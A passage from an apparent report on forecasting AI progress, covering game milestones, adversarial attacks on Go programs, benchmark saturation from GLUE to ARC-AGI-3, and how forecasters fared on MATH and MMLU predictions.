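| --- | --- | --- |
| Go with human-sized training | early 2034 | late 2024 |
| StarCraft 2 from video | mid-2022 | mid-2021 |
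| All Atari games | early 2025 | mid-2026 |
| Half of Atari games in 20 minutes | early 2023 | mid-2021 |

Half the researchers named a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. The columns differ because Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both groups, while Levermore took the medians from the first group only. This difference in method moves the Go date by nine years. The Atari forecast is just as unstable. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) combined the 2016 answers in a third way and got late 2033.

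Zhang and colleagues also disagree with Levermore about the outcome. They count the milestone as met because DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference scores on a standard set of 57 Atari games in March 2020. If so, the researchers were too pessimistic by about five years using Grace and colleagues' date, or by more than 13 using Zhang and colleagues' date. But the milestone was for "all Atari games", and there are several hundred, so Levermore's stricter verdict fits the wording better.

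The other three were not met, but AI systems came partway to each. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players on the European StarCraft 2 server in 2019, but it did not beat the very best. Zhang and colleagues describe it as using video input, but it actually received a list of units and their properties from the game software. On Atari, EfficientZero passed the human reference score on the median game of a 26-game set in 2021, but it took two hours of play instead of 20 minutes. AlphaGo Zero had trained on 4.9 million games when it beat the program that defeated Lee, a twentieth of the survey's figure for AlphaGo but still about a hundred times as many games as Lee had played.

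Lack of effort again makes the forecasts hard to score. Researchers gave AI an even chance within three years of beating the best human players at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. AI had not done so by 2022, but most winners of the yearly Angry Birds competition came from university laboratories with little computing power, and no large company had made a serious attempt. The forecast may still have been right, because a task counts as "feasible" if a laboratory could do it within a year, and one might have been able to.

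### From games to other abilities

Across all 32 milestones, including those outside games, Levermore judged that 10 had come true, while the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which areas would move fastest. However, writing and coding advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics advanced more slowly.

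A forecaster who expected games to keep leading AI progress after AlphaGo would therefore have been wrong. Games have a clear winner and take very little computation to simulate, so AlphaGo could learn from millions of games against itself. Few other tasks have both properties. Brundage concluded more broadly from AlphaGo that neural networks keep improving with more hardware and data, even beyond human level. That conclusion applied well outside games, but it included no dates.

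Game results are also a poor guide to how quickly AI will pass through the human range on other tasks. Brundage observed that extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength, and suggested that human players might occupy a narrow band of possible skill. But by Grace's dates, programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best player. Both can be true, because Brundage's observation covers only the top of the human range.

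### Superhuman programs that lose to simple tricks

An Elo rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has played, and it can be a poor guide to results against a new kind of opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, which by the Elo formula puts them about 600 points above it. Yet they play Go badly, and ordinary amateurs can beat them, so no single set of Elo numbers fits KataGo, the attackers and the amateurs.

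In the most reliable attack, the attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a ring of KataGo's own stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and strong human players can learn to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the attack, but Wang and colleagues could still beat the new version. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers, most of which had found another version of the ring attack. A forecaster in 2014 who perfectly predicted the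 ratings of later Go programs might still not have expected an amateur who knew the attack to beat them.

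## General tests from GLUE to ARC-AGI-3: how long a test stays useful

Unlike the Elo ratings of Go programs, most tests of language models have a top score, and since 2018 models have come close to it on one broad test after another. Each time, researchers have built a harder test, so a forecaster tracking general ability over many years has to work with a series of short trends.

### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

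In April 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues published GLUE, a set of nine tasks on short English texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The score is an average over the tasks, and the best model at release scored about 70. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman later gave the tasks to paid online workers, who practised on a few examples and averaged 87.1. Models passed that figure in June 2019, 14 months after release. Most of the gain came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict words in a large body of text before it trains on a particular task.

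By then Wang's group had already published a replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. It has eight harder tasks and a human baseline of 89.8, and the best score at launch was 71.5. Two models beat the human baseline in January 2021, 20 months after its release. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months.

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020, has about 14,000 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% right, where guessing would get 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8% without testing any experts. They used the results of good candidates in real exams, and guessed where they had no results. In December 2023 Google reported 90.04% for its Gemini Ultra model, which had combined 32 attempts at each question. With the usual single attempt it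 got 83.7%, so the date when AI passed the expert estimate depends on which method counts. Scores had little room to rise above 90%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to a later check by Gema and colleagues. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes MMLU as effectively solved.

Humanity's Last Exam followed in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, and the best models at release got about 9% right. It has no human baseline comparable to those of the other tests, because no single person knows enough to answer most of it. Its makers thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% with tools, but only on the questions without images. It scored 44.4% on the full test.

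The highest achievable score on this test may be far below 100%. If a model could match none of the stored answers to the 86 physics questions that failed the audit by Ansari and colleagues, it could score at most 57% on the original 202. GPT-5.6-Sol's 47.3% would then be only about 10 points below the maximum, but a forecaster looking at the raw score would have assumed that about 53 points remained.

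### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, avoid language and specialist knowledge. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most AI approaches scored under 20% on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5%, using a very large amount of computation on each puzzle.

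*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly contest, gives scores of 97% and 98% for two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. Models had reached that level by June 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists ten models released between June and November 2026 at exactly 98.5% in its *Results*. These models came from three companies, so 98.5% is probably the test's ceiling.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. Chollet and colleagues reported that May that o3 scored 3%. People averaged 60%, although at least two testers solved each puzzle. The best score on ARC Prize's list reached 89.2% by June 2026 and 95.8% by November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in ARC Prize's contest, which requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. It also mentions a model trained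 from scratch with only 76 million parameters, tiny for 2026, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. A score that would have looked like a breakthrough in 2025 therefore doesn't require anything close to general intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the setup

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they have to work out the controls and how to win by trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a team of human game designers made the games, and the benchmark launched on 25 March 2026. The score depends on how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives scores of 100% for humans and under 1% for the best AI systems. The human figure means that people managed to solve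 every game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

The Decoder, a news site, lists the ARC-AGI-3 launch results: 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok-4.20. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports little change for the next models, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In the table below, results in the "standard" column use ARC Prize's common setup for all models, and those in the "adapted" column use a setup with features from the model's own developer.

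| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores from October onwards come from Faisal, and most of the other figures come from ARC Prize. ARC Prize doesn't specify the setup used for each score, but its figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapted result that Faisal gives, and its 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is too high to be a standard score.

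The setups differ mostly in memory. A language model reasons at length before it acts, but in the standard setup it loses that reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it wrote down. OpenAI objected to this in July 2026. Its researchers wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not these games. When they let the model keep its reasoning, and summarised the older part of a long session instead of cutting it off, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a setup without company-specific features keeps the comparison fair.

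Since September, ARC Prize has reported results for both the standard and adapted setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model computes before it answers. In the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the adapted setup, it never fell below 96.7%, even with the effort set to "none". Letting the model remember its reasoning therefore raised the score more than letting it reason for longer. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the best standard run.

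The standard setup is better for comparing companies. The choice of setup affects the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup but trails it by 2 in the adapted one. The adapted setup is closer to what customers can use, and arguably closer to the human test, because a person playing the games remembers why they made the last move. ARC Prize still expects a future general AI to manage under the standard conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for resting large claims on the 99.9% from the adapted setup. A trend line has to use one setup throughout. Comparing that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard setup suggests a gain of 92 points in less than two months, but the gain within the standard setup was 55.

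Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems learned to finish the games. The forecast held for about five months, until GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

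### How long the tests lasted

The table shows how long after each test's release a model first reached the human baseline and first scored 90%, a rough common threshold for scores near the ceiling. Where the exact month is uncertain, the figure is an upper limit.

| Test | Released | Best early score | Human baseline | Months to human baseline | Months to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
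| GLUE | April 2018 | 70 | 87.1 | 14 | 20 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate) | 39 | 39 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 9% | none | | not reached |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | under 20% | 98% (better of two people) | at most 79 | 73 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 60% (average person) | at most 15 | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (adapted setup) | March 2026 | 0.37% | median human action count | 5 | 5 |

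The human baselines are defined so differently that they are barely comparable from row to row. For example, if ARC-AGI-2's baseline had been the score of the best people instead of the average, models would have needed longer to reach it.

Newer tests have not consistently worn out faster than older ones, though people often say they do. Kiela and colleagues argued in 2021, in the paper that introduced the testing platform Dynabench, that the time to human-level scores was shrinking. It was about 18 years for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, about 6 for ImageNet and about 1 for GLUE. But MMLU lasted more than twice as long as GLUE, and ARC-AGI-1 lasted longer than ImageNet. ARC-AGI-3 then lasted five months. A forecaster who had extended Kiela's trend would have expected every test after 2021 to last less than a year.

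Ott and colleagues (2022) studied a much larger set of 3,765 tests in language and image processing. Many quickly approached saturation, and many others never had more than a few users. Progress often came in bursts that nobody had foreseen, which makes it hard to forecast progress on a single test by fitting a smooth curve.

### An index of saturation

Neither study had a statistical rule for deciding when a test is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues proposed one in 2026 for tests of language models. They call a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but far below the ceiling, the test has stagnated, and a new method may make it useful again. The definition doesn't depend on reaching human level, since models can pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from each other.

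Their index uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²).

SE is a version of the standard error of the gap between the two models' scores, and R is the gap divided by SE. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, so √n is 100. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, SE is √[(0.0900 + 0.1204)/100] = 0.046. R is then 0.04/0.046 = 0.87, and S is about 0.47. If the fifth model scores 88% instead, R is 0.45 and S is about 0.82. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Of their 60 tests, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

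The formula divides by √n, whereas an ordinary standard error divides by n. Using n would make the standard error in the example ten times smaller. The gap between 90% and 88% would then be about 4.5 standard errors, far too large to be chance, and S would be practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because test sizes in their sample run from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. When they tried n instead, the order of the 60 tests stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. So the index is a reasonable way to rank tests by how tightly their top models cluster, but the count of 29 depends heavily on the formula.

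The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it doesn't measure distance from the ceiling. Five models scoring between 2% and 3% on 10,000 questions get an S of 0.81, which counts as high saturation. The five best ARC-AGI-2 scores on ARC Prize's list in November 2026 range from 93.8% to 95.8%, which gives an S of about 0.96 for a set of 120 puzzles. The launch scores of ARC-AGI-3, which range from 0.00% to 0.37%, also give about 0.96 if they are treated as ordinary percentages on its 135 games. ARC-AGI-2 was close to its ceiling and ARC-AGI-3 had just launched, so a forecaster has to look at the scores as well as the index. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that tight clusters at low scores are stagnation, not saturation, and that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

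The study's main conclusion is that tests saturate with age. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but on its own this difference is not statistically significant. Age had a more consistent effect in a regression that also accounted for test size, format and other features, though 60 tests is a small sample for separating the effects of so many features. The sample may also understate the effect of age, because most tests qualified by appearing in at least five developers' reports from 2022 to 2025, and developers had probably stopped reporting many of the most saturated old tests.

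Larger tests were less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, since a larger n lowers SE and so raises R for the same gap. The evidence that keeping questions secret doesn't help is weaker still, because only four of the 60 tests were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private tests could be anything from about 7% to 93%. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. ARC-AGI-1 has since become saturated, with ten models now tied at 98.5%.

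### What a short life does to a forecast

Scores are most informative between about 10% and 90%. That range is 4.4 units wide in log-odds, so the number of years a test spends in it is 4.4 divided by its yearly gain in log-odds. A test that goes from 20% to 40% in a year gains 0.98 and stays in the range for about four and a half years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best standard score rose from 0.37% to 7.8% in the first 106 days. At that rate, a test would cross the range in five months, during which a company may release only two or three important models.

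On 9 July 2026, a forecaster using only those two scores could have drawn a straight line through them, which gives 12% for 2 September and 16% for 9 November. Assuming a constant step in log-odds instead gives 30% and 76%. The best standard scores on those dates were 62.7% and 81.2%, so the straight line was about 51 and 65 points too low, and the log-odds forecast was 33 and 5 points too low. Two data points are too few to show whether the log-odds forecast's accuracy for November was more than luck. For the adapted setup, which ARC Prize had not yet started to report, even the log-odds forecast for September was 70 points too low.

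Forecasts over several years have to use a succession of tests, and scores on different tests can't be compared directly. A 90 on SuperGLUE and a 9% on Humanity's Last Exam were both top scores in their time, but the second came from much more capable models. Putting both tests on one scale requires running the same models on each, which is the idea behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

New tests are also not a random sample of what AI might be asked to do, because their makers choose tasks that current models fail. El Filali and Bedar recommend that leading models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test at the start, and they consider one that starts at 80% already useless. They also pass on advice from Ofir Press, a creator of the software test SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers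 tried each proposed question on several leading models and sent it to expert reviewers only if the models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached the reviewers.

Filtering out the questions that a model answers correctly can make its score rise later without any progress. Suppose a model always fails 500 of 1,000 proposed questions and gets each of the other 500 right half the time. On one run it will answer about 250 correctly, and the test's makers will keep the remaining 750. The model scored zero on these by construction, but it gets about 250 of them right half the time. If it takes the finished test, it will therefore answer about 125 of the 750 correctly, or 17%.

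Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong stored answers, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong and the question is kept. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed questions have wrong stored answers. If the model can solve 80% of the other 95, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and 5 bad ones, so 21% of the finished test is bad. If the model can solve 95% of them, more than half of the test is bad. Expert review removes some bad questions, but the problem gets worse as models improve. It may be one reason the audit of Humanity's Last Exam rejected so many questions.

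A very low score on a new test is poor evidence that AI is far from having the ability being tested. Models that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were already strong at mathematics and programming, and the test's makers had looked for something those models did badly. The fast rise in scores that follows is also a poor guide to the general speed of AI progress, because it starts from a weakness that developers have just learned about.

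### Harder, larger and refreshed tests

The usual remedy is to write harder questions, which is expensive. Esposito and Zhang model the usefulness of a question as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z is the degree to which developers or their models already know it. φ peaks when θ equals c, so a question best distinguishes the leading models when it is about as hard as they can manage. As c rises, test makers need harder questions, which only a few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of keeping a test useful grows faster and faster. They assume, rather than measure, that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, and their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a company that recruits such experts. It is still plausible that costs rise, since GLUE could draw on existing collections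 of sentences, while Humanity's Last Exam needed nearly 1,000 specialists and a $500,000 prize fund.

ARC-AGI-3 uses games that are new to everyone but that ordinary people can solve, so it needed designers and testers instead of professors. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public at $115 per session, or at least $57,500 before bonuses. The test stayed useful for five months in the adapted setup, and researchers can still use the standard setup to tell models apart.

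A larger test can separate models whose scores are close, but halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. By the index of Akhtar and colleagues, which uses √n in place of n, it would take sixteen times as many. Larger tests also cost more to run. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098, so four times as many games would cost about $104,000 for one model at one setting. More questions of the same difficulty don't help when every model scores close to the ceiling.

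Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests regularly, for example by rotating hidden questions. In Dynabench, an early attempt at this, people wrote questions that the current best model got wrong, researchers trained a new model on them, and the next round began. Esposito and Zhang favour a protected pool of live questions with public rules for running it, partly to keep the questions out of training data. But refreshing a test changes it, which makes scores harder for forecasters to compare over time. If the best score drops from 80% to 60% after an update, the new questions are harder, but measuring how much harder requires running older models on them, and companies often withdraw older models.

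ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than grids and games, because the test makers can't store an answer that nobody has thought of yet.

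## Mathematics scores: forecasts of 2021 and 2022 and their results

The best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics from early 2021, rose from 6.9% to about 95% in less than four years. Paid forecasters had predicted its scores year by year, with probabilities attached, which nobody had done for ImageNet or GLUE. They expected the rise to take much longer. By June 2022, the best score was already within two percentage points of their forecast for June 2025.

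### The MATH test

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who had published the MMLU exam benchmark a few months earlier, built MATH from problems in contests for strong American high-school students. It has 5,000 test problems. A model has to write its own answer, usually a number or a short expression, so guessing barely raises its score. The grading program checks only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still gets credit.

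According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right. In trials by the test's makers, people scored between 40% and 90%, and the highest scorer was a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores on MATH rose very slowly with model size, unlike scores on most other tests of text. They concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models. At least one person told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

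### The contest of August 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley and one of the test's makers, commissioned forecasts for MATH and three other benchmarks. He used Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people took part. They gave a probability distribution for the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The table shows their combined forecasts for the first date.

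| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | No, far above |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No, above |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Naming objects in pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

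About one in ten results should fall outside its 90% interval, but two of these four did. The MATH miss was also very large. Planned Obsolescence notes that the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

Progress was slower than forecast only on the adversarial test. Steinhardt found this worrying because resistance to deliberate attacks matters for safety, while the other three tests measure only ability. A result 4 points below forecast on one test is weak evidence of a general pattern, although the superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks also support it.

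The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous best score was about 7%. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high, and people would probably have remembered the contest as a case of slight overoptimism. When a record moves in a few large steps, a single release date can make a yearly forecast badly wrong in either direction.

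### Why the MATH forecast was so low

In August 2021, the only published scores came from the paper that introduced the test, so forecasters had no trend over time to extend. Every model's scores were low. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, scored under 15% on nearly every subject and difficulty level. The only available trend was a slow rise in scores with model size, which suggested that progress would be slow.

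The forecasters still expected scores to speed up. Their central forecasts for the four dates look like a curve that bends upwards, but in log-odds they are close to a straight line:

| Date | Forecast from August 2021 | Forecast in log-odds | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021 | | | 6.9% (−2.60 in log-odds) |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 69.6% |
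| June 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | at least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | at least 94.8% |

The last figure comes from Matthew Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus that was separate from Steinhardt's contest. It resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, so the best score has been at least that high since then.

Extrapolating the log-odds would have done no better, because the forecasters had in effect done that. Their forecast rises by roughly 0.7 a year in log-odds. They expected a rise of 0.67 by June 2022, but the actual score rose by 2.61 in a single jump, nearly four times as much. A steeper line would have helped only a little. Even at 0.98 a year, the pace of a test whose score goes from 20% to 40% in one year, MATH would have risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to only about 21% in June 2022.

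The jump came from several changes that Google made together. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) goes through them:

- Google started from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Size mattered less than one might expect, since a version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored only 7 points lower.
- It trained the model further on mathematical and technical text, including scientific papers. Earlier collections of web text had often filtered out formulas, and Google kept them in.
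- It prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, the test of grade-school word problems, this had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points.
- It had the model write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This majority vote added almost 17 points. It works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and wrong answers tend to differ from each other, while correct solutions all end in the same place.

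Without the vote, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still 20 points above the forecast. The 62-billion-parameter version got about 28% with a single answer, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had done badly on MATH in 2021. So the test's makers were right that progress would need more than size. The better methods arrived within 16 months, although the makers' remark was easy to read as a reason to expect slow progress.

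Forecasters could not have known these details, because chain-of-thought prompting only became popular with PaLM in April 2022, eight months after they gave their forecasts. But they could have allowed for a jump of some kind. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier test in which models predict the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its first paper, almost the same rise as on MATH. Minerva's gain in log-odds was about 12 times a typical first improvement in the fit that Erdil and Sevilla later published, which makes it rare but not unheard of. Forecasters should therefore have given a score of 50% by June 2022 a small probability, but a larger one than they did. Few people had yet tried to do well on MATH, which was another reason for a wide interval.

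Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had been careless, since the prize money came to about $20 per person for each question, or constrained, since Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution could be. Neither explains much of the MATH error. Eli Lifland did not use the full width that the site allowed on that question, and the result was even further out in his distribution than in the group's. Lifland has a good record as a forecaster. *Personal forecasting retrospective* gives his Brier score on one platform as 0.23, compared with a median of 0.301 for other forecasters. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters that had twice finished first in a forecasting league. They used software that did not limit the width of their distribution, and still put only about a 25% chance on a score above 50% by 2026.

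Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the contest's forecasters. When he first saw their forecast of 52% for 2025, he called it a big update. Their trend implied 80% by 2028, which he wrote "still just seems wild to me".

### The forecasts for June 2023

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for the following June. He and his research group spent about an hour on them. For MATH, they estimated the gain in several ways and compared the answers.

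Steinhardt estimated that scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, and extending that rate gave 85%. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after a large first jump, so he cut the rate to 60% of its past value and got 71%. He also listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better method than majority vote, and estimated a gain of about 21 points, which again gave 71%. He put a 12% chance on almost no progress, based on how often laboratories had published relevant papers. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus forecast was 74% and partly because he had forecast too low before.

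Steinhardt noticed that two existing models were good at different MMLU subjects. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva was 20.1 points better on the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the test. A model with both strengths would score 67.5 + 20.1 × 19/57 = 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters expected only 72.5% a year later, and Steinhardt said at the time that this seemed too low.

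| | MATH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score, June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results fell well inside Steinhardt's distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. But his intervals were wide. For MATH, he gave an 80% chance to the range from 55% to 90%, so a result inside it was not a great achievement. A simple rule would have done equally well on MMLU, where extending past gains of about 1.2 points a month also gives 82%. On MATH, his reasoning clearly helped. The straight line was 15 points too high, and a constant step in log-odds from the 2021 and 2022 scores would have given 88%, or 18 points too high. That method had been far too low before Minerva, and it overshot afterwards because it extrapolated from a one-off jump.

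Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) also checks whether he had been right for the right reasons. The new MATH record came from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. Most of the improvements he had listed had happened and were about as large as he expected, but he had also made errors, some of which cancelled out. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and he had not considered that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respect. GPT-4 got only 1.5 billion tokens (words and word-pieces) of extra mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

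The contest's rules also affected the result. The same OpenAI paper described a method for picking the best of many solutions that added about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded it because of its training data. Weeks after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run programs. One of the test's makers objected that the forecasts assumed no calculator and that a program can find some answers by trying a thousand possibilities. Depending on the rules, the best score in the summer of 2023 was about 70%, 80% or 84%, a range about four times as wide as Steinhardt's error on MATH.

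For later dates, extrapolation worked better. Extrapolating from the 2022 and 2023 results at a constant rate in log-odds gives 89% for 1 January 2025, 6 points below the 94.8% at which Barnett's question resolved. The 2021 forecast for June 2025 was already 43 points below that result.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, a larger group of forecasters made predictions about MATH. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The 169 participants were either superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on earlier questions) or experts on one of the threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of individual and group work, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

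The first stage overlapped with the release of Google's Minerva. The superforecasters' early forecasts for the best MATH score in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, so they thought much improvement on Google's already announced score was very unlikely. Steinhardt suspects that many of them had not heard of that score. By the final stage they had raised their forecasts a good deal, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The AI experts' final median forecast was 80%.

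In 2025 the institute reviewed the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
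| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If forecasters are unbiased, the probabilities they give to progress at least as fast as what actually occurred should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' averages were well below that. However, four questions about language models are not independent, because the same few advances drove progress on all of them.

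The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

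Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. This is weak evidence for using simple rules to forecast AI benchmarks because, according to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. MATH scores change quickly, and a forecast that they would stay at 50.3% would have been much less accurate than the experts' forecast of 80%.

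### The Olympiad gold medal

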